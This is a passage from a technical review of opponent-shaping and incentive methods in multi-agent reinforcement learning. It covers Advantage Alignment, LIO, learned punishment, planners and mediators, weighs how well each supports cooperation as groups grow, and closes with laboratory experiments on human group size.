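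Research on larger groups has turned to a different method, Advantage Alignment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies it to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors by default, and states that LOLA and M-FOS scale poorly beyond simple games.

A replication of the 2023 experiments could build on ucl-dark's *Pax*, open-source software from SHAPER's developers that supports matrix games with any number of players and a multi-player version of the grid game. The grid game would be a particularly useful test because one of SHAPER's tactics there may not work in a group. In Khan and colleagues' two-player experiments, the shaper began each trial by collecting almost all the tokens, especially those for defection, which left its co-player with little except tokens for cooperation. Both agents then earned more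 than 21 points per episode, about four times as much as a pair of naive learners. With several co-players spread across the grid, a lone shaper might not reach the defection tokens first.

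## Simulations of Advantage Alignment in larger groups

The tests of opponent shaping with the most agents used a method called Advantage Alignment. In one test, seven agents harvested a shared resource. In another, agents played companies and investors facing a changing climate, with ten or more agents in the largest runs. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did much better than ordinary learners in both tests, which is the strongest evidence so far that shaping can work in larger groups. But most or all of the agents in each training run shared parameters, so it is unclear whether they influenced each other's learning or learned as a single agent.

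### From advantages to reciprocity

An agent's advantage measures how much better a step turned out than the agent expected. Before the step, the agent estimates its future reward, V. Once everyone has acted, it makes a second estimate, Q, which takes those actions into account. The advantage is A = Q − V. If an agent expects 10 points and then expects 12 after a co-player leaves an apple for it, its advantage is 2. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make the agent's own action more likely after a positive advantage and less likely after a negative one.

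In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) added a term for the agent's influence on others. They assumed that each co-player favours the actions it expects to bring it the most reward. If a co-player has just helped the agent, the agent can encourage it to do so again by making it better off in later steps, because the helpful action then leads to more reward for the co-player. An agent should therefore favour actions that benefit its co-players when its own recent past has gone well.

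With n players, agent i replaces its ordinary advantage at step t with

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Pᵢ(t) · Σⱼ Aⱼ(t), where Pᵢ(t) = γAᵢ(t − 1) + γ²Aᵢ(t − 2) + …

Pᵢ(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages, the other sum runs over all its co-players, and β sets the weight of shaping. The sign of the added term depends on whether the agent's past went better or worse than expected and on whether the current step helps or harms the co-players. The table gives Duque and colleagues' names for the four cases and shows how the term changes the probability of the agent's action in each.

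| Agent's recent past | Step helps co-players | Step harms co-players |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely (cooperative) | Less likely (empathetic) |
| Worse than expected | Less likely (vengeful) | More likely (spiteful) |

In the two-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term can also be written as a product of advantages.

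Advantage Alignment takes much less computation than LOLA because no agent has to simulate another's learning step. Each agent's advantages can be estimated once per update and used by the whole group, so ten agents need ten sets of estimates, compared with 90 predictions for ten LOLA agents. But the method requires knowing or estimating every co-player's rewards, which is easy when one developer trains the whole group and harder when rivals train their agents separately.

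The shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment, unlike LOLA, does not tend to push agents away from an equilibrium they have reached. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term does not push agents out of it either. A group's outcome may therefore depend heavily on what happens early in training.

### Repaying the group as a whole

The n-player rule is the two-player rule with the co-players' advantages added together, as if they were a single opponent. The agent's response therefore doesn't depend on which co-player helped or harmed it. Suppose player 2 has recently given agent 1 three points and player 3 has taken one point from it. Agent 1 is two points ahead, so the rule favours any action that helps its co-players on balance. It encourages giving a point to player 3 as strongly as giving one to player 2, and it even encourages giving player 3 two points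 if player 2 loses one as a result. If a single defector leaves agent 1 worse off than expected, the rule encourages harming the whole group, including cooperators.

Adding up the advantages has a benefit, because the shaping term doesn't fade as the group grows. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 − r/n and its co-players gain r(n − 1)/n between them. Leaving aside later effects on the contributor's own reward, the rule favours contributing when βγP is above

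(n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

The same formula gave the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation under permanent punishment, where the whole group also responds together. With r = 1.5, this threshold therefore stays below 0.67 for any group size.

But the rule may overstate how much influence an agent has. It credits every co-player with all of the agent's past gain, even though each caused only part of it. In a large group of independent learners, an agent could keep rewarding co-players that hardly respond to it. The rule is more accurate when the co-players change together, as they do when they share parameters.

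The game itself may still allow targeted responses, and an agent may learn to use them because they raise its own reward.

### Seven agents sharing a harvest

Commons Harvest Open is a game from Melting Pot, a set of test environments for groups of learning agents. Seven agents move around an area with six apple bushes and get one point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby, and never grows back if none do. Each agent has an incentive to eat quickly before the others can, but if they all do, the bushes die out. The agents see only their immediate surroundings, as raw pixels, and can zap each other with a beam.

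Duque and colleagues trained five copies of the current policy alongside two earlier versions of it, and updated the policy using only the current copies' experience. They then tested five copies of the finished policy with two exploiters. The score is the five copies' average reward, scaled so that an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a baseline agent trained for a billion steps scores 1.

Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, while the next best methods, including PPO, averaged 0.94. PPO agents trained to maximise the group's summed reward averaged 0.39.

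These scores come from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so they do not measure typical performance. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best run therefore favours methods whose results vary widely. A gap of 0.69 is large, but the averages over all ten runs could be much closer.

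The agents' behaviour depended on β. At β = 0.5, the agents in most runs ended up eating apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, agents guarded a bush, ate its apples with some restraint and zapped anyone who came near. At β = 2, the agents in most runs ended up moving along fixed paths and eating only some of the apples on each bush, which kept the bushes alive.

The guarding policy scored highest in the test. The policy at β = 2 benefited the group most, but greedy agents exploited it and it did badly against them. The winning agents partly solved the problem by dividing the commons into private plots. An agent that keeps others away from its bush gets most of the benefit of its own restraint, and a zap affects the intruder without punishing everyone else. This avoids dilution of influence, but it is impossible in games where nobody can be excluded, such as the ordinary public goods game.

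The test also measures how well the agents withstand exploiters, which is narrower than opponent shaping. All the policies, including the exploiters', are fixed during evaluation, so a high score doesn't show that the agents changed what another agent learned.

### An economy of companies and investors

The second test comes from the 2026 study of a simulated economy called InvestESG. During 100 simulated years, each company repeatedly decides what share of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and each investor chooses which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought destroy part of the companies' capital. These events become more likely over time, but the companies' combined spending on mitigation slows the increase. Mitigation is a public good because each company that spends on it gives up capital, while all the companies benefit.

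With its original settings, the simulation was not much of a dilemma. Even when investors cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental scores, the final outcome hardly changed. For a simplified version of the economy, Duque and colleagues proved that the incentives depend on how effective mitigation is. Very ineffective mitigation isn't worthwhile even for the companies as a group. If mitigation is effective enough, a company will pay for it out of self-interest. In between, the group would gain from mitigation but no single company would.

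They tried multiplying the effectiveness of mitigation by 50, 70 and 100, and chose 70 because socially minded investors made the clearest difference at that value. This makes the simulation a better test of cooperation but a poorer guide to climate policy, since the original value reflected estimates of what limiting warming to 1.5°C would require.

With the default five companies and three investors, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, even when the PPO investors had an extra incentive to favour green companies. It also spread capital more evenly among the companies. Surprisingly, its companies spent the least on mitigation. They invested when climate risk was rising and then stopped, while PPO companies spent erratically throughout. Both algorithms reached about the same final level of risk.

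Reduced free-riding does not easily explain this pattern. Selfish learners should contribute too little to a public good, yet the PPO companies contributed more than the Advantage Alignment companies. At least some of the extra wealth must have come from better timing and coordination.

### How many agents were there?

To test larger groups, Duque and colleagues increased the number of companies and investors together while keeping the economy's initial capital the same. As the group grew, each company owned a smaller part of the economy and received a smaller share of the benefit from its own mitigation, which made the dilemma harder. They compared Advantage Alignment with two versions of PPO that maximised everyone's summed reward, running each method ten times.

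The summed-reward learners failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suspect that, with more agents, it becomes too hard to tell whose action changed the total reward. Advantage Alignment kept finding much the same solution in groups of up to 10 agents.

It is unclear whether ten agents means five companies and five investors or ten of each. The paper describes two companies and two investors as four agents in total, but the chart's caption counts the same group as two. Since only companies pay for mitigation, the largest group facing the public goods problem had either five members or ten.

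The number of separate learners was smaller still. All the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, so Advantage Alignment trained two policies however many agents took part. According to the listed settings, every PPO agent had its own parameters, so the summed-reward method would have had to train ten policies for five companies and five investors.

Duque and colleagues explain that sharing parameters made Advantage Alignment more stable but made PPO worse, so they used the better version of each in their main comparison. This is reasonable for comparing practical methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. They also don't report whether summed-reward learners with shared parameters would have coped with larger groups.

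The same problem affects other research on groups. In experiments on Harvest and Cleanup, two similar dilemmas, *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) used separate parameters for each agent in its selfish baseline but shared parameters in every other method. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) include PPO with shared and with separate parameters in *SocialJax*, their set of nine social dilemmas. They note that sharing speeds up training, while separate policies prevent "convergence to uniform conventions".

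### Many agents, one learner

Parameter sharing removes dilution of influence because one update changes many agents at once. In the earlier calculation with proportional tit-for-tat, one reciprocator in a group of ten was too few to make cooperation worthwhile, while nine were more than enough. If the agents learn independently, the first to reciprocate does so alone. When all ten share a policy, they start to reciprocate at the same update, so each agent immediately has nine reciprocating co-players.

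Sharing a policy also prevents agents from free-riding on other agents' shaping. A company in InvestESG cannot learn a separate, more selfish policy that exploits the others by leaving mitigation to them, because they would adopt the same policy in the same update. Companies can still act differently if they observe different things, and Duque and colleagues found that the companies learned to share the burden of mitigation.

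As the discussion of coalitions showed, a shared policy also has to account for how each action affects the other agents. Advantage Alignment adds that effect, so agents that share a policy and use Advantage Alignment behave much like a coalition with a single owner.

A similar effect occurs in a method for pairs of agents. Naive learners usually update on a batch of episodes, so one action in one episode has little influence on the next policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) makes up for this by adding the shaper's effects over the whole batch, since the shaper plays in every episode. A shared policy makes up for group size in the same way, since it plays in almost every seat. A lone shaper in a group of ten has only one seat, so it has no effects from other seats to add.

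Training in InvestESG was also centralised, so the learning process could use information about all the agents, though each acted separately afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues point out that centralised training turns many learning problems into one, which avoids the problem of co-players that keep changing. But centralised training is impossible when different developers must build their agents separately, which is the situation opponent shaping is meant to address.

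### A bias towards the common good

Part of Advantage Alignment's success may come from an error in its estimates. Duque and colleagues explain that the network estimating an agent's future reward lags behind as the agent's policy improves. Early in training, the network therefore underestimates this reward, and the agent's steps keep turning out better than estimated. Its past advantages then have a positive sum on average, even if no other agent has helped it.

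Call this average b. The rule then adds βγb times the co-players' advantages to the agent's own, whatever the co-players have done. If βγb equals 1, the agent weights everyone's advantages equally, as if it were maximising the summed reward. With the listed settings of β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this requires b to be about 5.6, but smaller values also push the agent towards cooperation. As the estimates catch up, b approaches zero and the bias disappears.

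Duque and colleagues argue that this early push keeps agents from settling into mutual defection. If so, some of the cooperation arises because agents temporarily give weight to the others' rewards, not because they have learned to influence the other agents. This bias would exist even if the co-players could not learn.

It cannot be the whole explanation, since agents that explicitly maximised the summed reward failed in larger groups. A temporary bias may work better than a permanent one because it lets the agents pursue their own rewards once cooperation has begun. Parameter sharing may also explain the difference, since only the Advantage Alignment agents used it.

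The researchers' choice of settings also pushes towards the common good. In InvestESG, they chose the settings for both methods that produced the most total wealth. A company training an agent for its own profit would instead choose the value of β that earned it the most, and that value might be lower.

### What the exploiters show

The best reply to these doubts is that agents trained with Advantage Alignment also do well alongside outsiders. If parameter sharing had only made them cooperate unconditionally, two exploiters in Commons Harvest should have taken advantage of them, as exploiters seem to have done with the summed-reward agents. In a two-player negotiation game, PPO agents trained on summed rewards also cooperated with each other but failed to retaliate when selfish agents exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and protected themselves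 against a player that always defected.

This is good evidence that the agents learned conditional behaviour, and that their success doesn't depend on everyone sharing their policy. But the five copies made up most of the group in Commons Harvest, and they had trained with two outsiders in every game, which were earlier versions of themselves that no longer learned. The copies never trained with an independent learner, so the results don't show how one would respond to them. Duque and colleagues report no test with outsiders for InvestESG.

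### How to separate the explanations

Influence over learners, parameter sharing and the early bias could all have contributed. Researchers could separate them by changing one feature at a time in the same game, at several group sizes. To remove the early bias, they could subtract the average value of P, so that an agent responds only when its past has gone better or worse than usual. If only one explanation is correct, the results should be as follows.

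| Change | If influence explains the success | If parameter sharing does | If the early bias does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every agent its own parameters | Cooperation survives | Cooperation fails | Cooperation survives |
| Remove the early bias | Cooperation survives | Cooperation survives | Cooperation fails |
| Put one Advantage Alignment agent among separate naive learners | The learners cooperate more | No effect on the learners | Little effect on the learners |

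The third change is the most direct test of opponent shaping, but it would need a further control to separate two explanations for cooperation. A naive learner may cooperate because the shaper's final strategy makes cooperation worthwhile, or because the shaper guided it there by changing its own behaviour along the way. Lee and colleagues separated these explanations in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Their shaper's co-player cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds by the end of training, but in only 14.1 per cent when they repeated the interaction with the shaper using its final policy from the start. Most of the cooperation therefore depended on how the shaper changed its behaviour during training.

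The same control would work in a group, and the experiment would need only modest computing time. A run took about four hours on one graphics processor in InvestESG and 24 hours in Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues' version of Commons Harvest Open, like the rest of their set, trains at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's standard software. It already supports separate parameters, but someone would have to add Advantage Alignment.

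An independent replication would be valuable. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and failed in all six runs. They had to rebuild the method because no code for that experiment was available, and they tried two sets of payoffs because the original paper doesn't list the ones it used. The failure could come from a difference in the set-up. It doesn't contradict the results for larger groups, but it shows that the method may be sensitive to details.

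### Other recent methods

Most other recent shaping research offers no evidence on larger groups, even when its mathematics allows for them. Meulemans and colleagues define their problem for any number of agents, but their explanation of how learning awareness leads to cooperation comes from the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

The 2026 study by Weis and colleagues likewise allows for any number of agents but tests only two. Its agents learned to cooperate after training with a mix of learners and fixed strategies, but when the researchers identified the co-player at the start of each game, the agents ended up defecting. Cooperation therefore depended on each agent having to infer from the play whom it was facing. In a group of ten, an agent would have to do this for nine co-players at once, who would also be influencing one another.

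Lee and colleagues also tested only pairs. Their method, DUOS, discovers its own learning rule instead of using one that researchers designed. In the most complex of the five test games, a coin-collecting game, this rule was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning and showed little sign of shaping. Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup, the usual tests for larger groups, to future work.

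## Simulations of agents that learn to reward and punish

In most of the experiments so far, agents influenced one another only through their ordinary moves, which makes it hard to tell how much an agent gave up to shape the others. In another line of research, agents can reward or punish each other directly. These targeted responses need not weaken as the group grows, and researchers can record how much the giver loses each time. They can also see whether agents leave the rewarding and punishing to others. Ordinary learners do, and most of the methods that restore cooperation either reduce the giver's loss to almost nothing or take the decision to reward or punish away from the agents.

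### Learning what to pay

An agent with an extra action for sending rewards seldom learns to use it well. Its learning rule evaluates an action by what happens later in the same episode, but a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, often over many episodes. The giver's learning rule therefore doesn't credit the reward for the improvement.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this problem with a form of opponent shaping called LIO. A LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that observes what the others do and sets a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

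1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the second episode, less a charge for what it gave away in the first.

For the fourth step, agent i calculates

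Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂φᵢ) · (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ′),

where φᵢ stands for the parameters of its incentive function and θⱼ′ for co-player j's parameters after the update. As in LOLA's shaping term, each product combines agent i's effect on j's learning with j's effect on agent i's return. The main difference is that LIO waits for the co-players' updates and measures the result, while LOLA predicts them. There is one product per co-player, so the work grows in proportion to the group.

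The prisoner's dilemma shows how this leads to cooperation. Suppose the players ignore past moves, and agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of x for cooperating and y for defecting. Agent 2 loses one point by cooperating, so its gradient points towards cooperation when x − y is greater than 1. Agent 1 gains two points whenever agent 2 cooperates, so it keeps raising x and lowering y. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation this way, but their proof ignores what an agent loses by giving rewards. When a LIO agent met an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself.

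### Escape Room and Cleanup

In the N-player Escape Room, an agent that leaves through a door gets 10 points, but the door opens only if a set number of the other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. Two LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, with one at the lever and the other at the door. Three LIO agents, two of which had to pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners got negative totals. Learners with an extra action for giving rewards succeeded in only some of the 20 runs, as did LOLA agents with the same action.

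LIO also found the best outcome in a game with five agents and three at the lever. This is the only version with much room for second-order free-riding, because two agents can leave through the door and each would prefer the other to reward the three at the lever. With two or three players, only one agent leaves, so no one else at the door can benefit from the rewards it gives. The temptation with five players is mild, because either agent at the door would still be almost 7 points ahead after rewarding all three.

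Yang and colleagues also tested LIO in Cleanup, where agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, which earns no points. With two LIO agents, one cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined score approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. But this game too had only one agent giving rewards, so it could not test whether several harvesters would each contribute to rewarding a cleaner.

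### The price of giving

LIO agents are also penalized very little for the incentives they give. The penalty applies only to the incentive function and is scaled by a weight. Yang and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to this weight. Because the penalty applies from the start but the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned, a high weight can push all incentives to zero before they have any effect. They set the weight to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room they used the full penalty, but trained the incentive function on it at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

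A low weight on the giver's payments can hide the free-rider problem. In a public goods game with ten players and r = 1.5, a contributor loses 0.85 and each co-player gains 0.15, so no player would gain by paying a co-player 0.85 to contribute. At the weight used in Cleanup, however, that payment would count as only 0.000085, and paying for contributions would look profitable in groups of up to about 15,000. LIO's success in Cleanup is therefore good evidence that agents can learn whom to pay and for what, but weak evidence that they would do so if their payments counted in full.

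### Why punishers lose ground

Dong and colleagues studied naive learners whose own reward falls when they punish. They used the earlier ten-player game, in which a punisher gives up 0.35 to take 2 from a defector, and also let agents stay out of the game for a fixed reward of 1.

Without punishers, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. When many agents contributed, defectors earned more than contributors. Once most agents were defecting, agents did better by staying out. When few took part, a small group of contributors could again earn more than those outside.

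Punishers who target only defectors do not stop this cycle, because naive learners drift away from punishing. For any agent i, the gradient towards punishing minus the gradient towards merely contributing is

−k Σⱼ θⱼ,D,

where k is the 0.35 that a punisher gives up, θⱼ,D is co-player j's probability of defecting, and the sum runs over all the co-players. In the paper's full derivation, which measures payoffs by shares of the group, the sum is also divided by n. Either way, the difference is never positive. When Dong and colleagues calculated the direction of learning from every mix of strategies, none led to lasting cooperation.

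Stable cooperation was possible with either of the two changes described earlier. The first was to punish contributors who did not punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) notes that Robert Axelrod called second-order rules of this kind metanorms. Dong and colleagues plotted three training runs. One reached stable cooperation, and the other two fell back into the cycle.

The second relies on homophily, the tendency of similar agents to behave alike. Punishers and mere contributors count as similar, and agents of the less common type switch to the other with probability 0.2. Suppose each agent punishes with probability 0.6, merely contributes with probability 0.3 and defects with probability 0.1. In the version divided by n, the pressure against punishing is about 0.03, while the push towards the majority is 0.12 in favour of it. If agents instead punish with probability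 0.3 and merely contribute with probability 0.6, the same push works against punishing.

Homophily therefore helps only where punishing is already common enough. As Dong and colleagues strengthened the push towards homophily, the share of starting points that led to cooperation levelled off at about 40 per cent. Without that push, the share stayed at zero even when they changed the game's main parameters by 20 per cent.

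### What a learning-aware punisher would gain

Because these agents are naive, the formula leaves out what a shaper would gain when defectors learn to contribute. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues let a punisher look one learning step ahead and found that the result depends on how fast its co-players learn.

Suppose nobody in the group of ten punishes yet and everyone defects half the time. An agent that punishes for one round loses 0.0175 per co-player, again using payoffs divided by n. If the co-players' step size is β, each one's probability of contributing rises by 0.2β, which adds 0.06β per round to the punisher's payoff. If the change lasts only one round, β must be above about 0.3 for the punisher to gain overall.

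The full expression in the appendix gives a higher required step size, about 0.5, because the co-players are also drifting towards defection and will need more punishment. That is a very large step for a learner whose range runs from 0 to 1. In groups of more than 20, no step size is large enough if nobody else punishes.

A shaper that looks further ahead has a much stronger incentive to punish. Ignoring the drift, if the change in the co-players lasted and the shaper's discount factor were 0.96, a step size of about 0.01 would be enough to make punishing worthwhile in a group of ten. In a group of a hundred, the step size would need to be about 0.12, because each converted defector is worth less to the shaper and each punishment has less effect. Learning awareness can therefore reverse the pressure against punishing, but this becomes harder as the group grows.

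### From three agents to ten

Dong and colleagues then ran Cleanup with three, five and ten agents, and Harvest, which resembles Commons Harvest, with ten. Each agent learned separately how to act in the game and whether to reward, punish or ignore each co-player. Giving an incentive reduced the giver's own reward by a tenth of the incentive's size. The agents shared a network for processing images but otherwise had their own parameters, so these groups contained many learners, unlike the groups in the main Advantage Alignment experiments.

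A similarity loss, which each agent minimises alongside its usual objectives, encourages homophily by penalising the agent when its incentives differ from those of others in its group. A clustering program groups agents that have recently cleaned or harvested similar amounts.

With this loss, the agents learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. Without it, they did much worse, especially in the larger groups, and fell below all the rival methods in Cleanup with five and ten agents. Even with three agents, the rewards cleaners received fluctuated sharply without the loss.

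In a five-agent run with the similarity loss, some agents began to reward those who cleaned the river after about 2 million steps, while others free-rode, collecting the resulting apples without rewarding anyone. The group's total fluctuated until about 3.3 million steps, when the loss began to align the agents' incentives. By 3.9 million steps, three agents were harvesting apples and rewarding the other two for cleaning.

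LIO learned to cooperate within 2 million steps in the three-agent Cleanup game but was less effective with more agents. Second-order free-riding probably doesn't explain this if LIO kept its usual low charge for giving rewards, as Dong and colleagues' description suggests. Noisier estimates of each agent's influence may be part of the reason, but the game also became harder. Between the three-agent and five-agent versions, the map grew from 10 by 10 to 25 by 18 squares, and the setting for apple regrowth fell from 0.3 to 0.05. The five-agent and ten-agent versions are easier to compare because they differ only in map size and the number of agents.

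### Does the similarity loss solve the dilemma?

Once enough agents have discovered which incentives work, the similarity loss spreads their use and keeps it from collapsing. Agents still have to discover those incentives themselves, because the loss does not tell them whom to reward or punish. Dong and colleagues add that the loss does not require anyone to decide which actions count as defection, which is difficult in a game with long sequences of moves.

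But the designer still has to build this tendency into the agents. If one owner removed the loss from its agent, that agent could stop rewarding the cleaners while the other harvesters continued. Owners would then face the same dilemma in deciding whether to adopt the loss.

A direct test would train one agent without the loss among nine that have it. If that agent earned more than the others, the method would depend on owners being unable to opt out. The published comparison removed the loss from every agent at once, which shows that the group needs it but not whether a single agent would earn more without it.

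### Punishing by rule

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave every agent a built-in rule for punishing, so the agents learn how to play the game but not whether to follow the rule. Each agent first trains a network to recognise which of a co-player's actions harm the agent most, and treats these as defections. It then imposes larger fines for more harmful actions, and punishes a co-player less often if earlier fines have not reduced that player's defections.

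Tang and colleagues argue that these agents converge to cooperation in a repeated public goods game. For a contribution of one unit, the gradient towards contributing is proportional to

r/n − 1 + (n − 1)δ,

where δ is the fine from each co-player. The cost of punishing does not appear, because an agent pays it whether it contributes or defects. With five players and r = 3, a defector gains 0.4, so four fines of more than 0.1 each are enough to deter it. In simulations, everyone cooperated when each fine was at least 0.3, even if imposing it cost the punisher as much as 1.4.

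In the main five-player experiment, each fine was 0.7, so one punisher could deter a defector alone. The other four players could switch off their punishment rule without losing cooperation, so each player would prefer to leave the punishing to another. Making the rule compulsory removes this volunteer's dilemma.

The method also produced high total rewards in games with two, four and twelve agents. Most of the comparison agents, which could punish as an ordinary action, did not learn to punish well. Reducing punishment when it did not work made little difference when all agents used the rule. In the twelve-agent game, their total reward was 439.3 with this feature and 438.8 without it. The feature mainly kept agents from wasting reward on opponents that never changed.

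### An outside planner

Another approach shifts the burden of rewarding and punishing to a party outside the game. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a planner that observes the players' actions and gives them extra rewards or fines. Like LOLA, the planner looks one learning step ahead, but it maximises the players' total reward instead of its own, so it has no reason to wait for someone else to reward or punish them.

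In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, both learners cooperated 98.7 per cent of the time with the planner and 0.004 per cent without it. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation became common, as Oliver's analysis of incentives predicts. The payments became smaller over time, but when Baumann and colleagues turned the planner off, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 per cent. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, it stayed at 99.6 per cent after they turned the planner off.

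The planner also led ten players to cooperate in a larger prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses one point and each of the nine others gains a third of a point. No player would gain by compensating another for cooperating, since it would give up a full point to get back a third. The planner counts the benefit to all nine, so the same compensation is worthwhile.

These results depend on the planner having good information and giving its own costs little weight (only 0.0002). In most of the two-player experiments, the planner knew exactly how each change would affect the players' expected rewards. When it had to estimate those effects, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and its average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

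### One generous player

A planner can instead join the game as a player. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, placed one trained agent among three simulated conditional cooperators, players who tend to give more when others do. The four played 25 rounds of a public goods game with r = 1.6. The trained agent could not pay or fine anyone, so it had to influence the others through its own contributions.

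The trained agent learned to give heavily in the first seven rounds and then less, although still more than an ordinary player would. The other players' contributions began to rise noticeably around the tenth round, after it had cut back. Contributions were 8 to 9 per cent higher than in groups of four conditional cooperators.

The agent's reward depended only on what the others gave, so it ignored what it lost by giving. The reported increase is about 3 units over the whole game. If this is the increase in the three co-players' giving, as the average levels suggest, the trained agent's share of the benefit is about 1.2 units. The agent loses 0.6 for each unit it gives, so it comes out ahead only if it gives less than about two units more than it otherwise would have. A self-interested agent might therefore stop giving much sooner. The conditional cooperators also follow a fixed learning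 rule and never try to shape the trained agent in return.

### A mediator that players can refuse

Players may also hand over their decisions voluntarily. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) introduced a mediator that acts for any player who commits to it. The players learn separately, without sharing parameters, and the mediator learns alongside them.

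A mediator that simply maximises its members' reward encourages free-riding. In a three-player public goods game with r = 2, it contributes for both members whenever two players commit to it. The third player then gets 4/3 by staying out, but would get only 1, like everyone else, by joining.

Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints. On average, members must do at least as well as they would by leaving, and outsiders must do no better than they would by joining. The mediator meets the second constraint by cooperating less when someone stays out. With two of three players committed, it should ideally contribute 75 per cent of the time, which lowers the outsider's reward to 1. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time.

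The table shows the average reward in a single-round game, where 1 is the highest reward the group can reach by cooperating. The multiplier r was 2 for the two smaller groups and 5 for the largest.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

This is some of the best evidence of cooperation among separate learners in groups of this size. The mediator succeeds partly because its threat is credible. In the earlier example of a coalition without commitment, the remaining members would rather keep contributing after someone left. Here they have already let the mediator decide whether they contribute, so no one has to volunteer to punish.

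Commitment was harder to sustain in a ten-round game in which players' contributions built up. With three players, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 when players could leave after every round and 0.99 when they had to commit for the whole game. With ten players, the constrained mediator reached 0.73, while the unconstrained mediator achieved nothing.

Carrying out the mediator's threat also hurts its own members. In the single-round game with ten players, if one stays out, the mediator can contribute for the other nine at most 56 per cent of the time if it is to remove the outsider's advantage. Members are hurt even when players stay out only by accident or while exploring. In the 25-player game, each player committed about 93 per cent of the time. If their choices were independent, all 25 would commit in 18 per cent of rounds, so the mediator would often have to withhold cooperation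 from members who had committed.

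## Laboratory experiments with people

People adapt to their co-players and try to anticipate how their co-players will adapt, so they resemble shapers more closely than naive learners do. Economists have compared groups of different sizes since at least 1963. In most repeated games, pairs cooperate far more than groups of four or more. The exceptions are mainly games where the benefit of cooperating grows with group size or where players only have to coordinate.

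### Repeated dilemmas with two to nine players

Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed a game that allows an unusually clean comparison of group sizes. Each player earns 14 when everyone cooperates and 10 when everyone defects, while a lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these extremes, payoffs depend on the share of co-players who cooperate. If players punish defection permanently, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 at every group size, so this threshold cannot explain any decline in cooperation in larger groups.

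Participants played 21 games, averaging about a minute each, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. They saw what share of their group was cooperating but not who was defecting, so they could not target a response at one co-player.

Participants cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs, and the rate fell steadily with group size to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more almost never had all their members cooperating at once. From the first seven games to the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three, but it did not rise in larger groups.

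Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. As in the earlier calculation, cooperating is the better choice only if each co-player is likely enough to follow permanent punishment. In this experiment, that chance had to be at least 0.2 per cent in a pair, 12 per cent in a group of four and 45 per cent in a group of nine. The opening moves fit this explanation, because each extra member lowered initial cooperation by about 4 points, before anyone in that game had seen a defection.

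The calculation ranks the group sizes correctly but overestimates how much people cooperate. A 12 per cent chance is a low threshold, yet cooperation in groups of four mostly collapsed within the first minute.

Dilution of influence may be part of the reason, because it varies with group size in this design. Suppose one co-player uses proportional tit-for-tat and the others never change. A very patient player who cooperates one extra time gives up 4 points and gets back 8 in a pair, 2 in a group of three and 0.125 in a group of nine. At all five sizes, a player gains from cooperating only if every co-player reciprocates, which means trusting one person in a pair and eight in a group of nine.

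People cooperated less at every group size when a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18, or when a lone cooperator earned 2 instead of 6. When a lone defector earned 22, group size no longer had a significant effect, partly because even pairs cooperated less.

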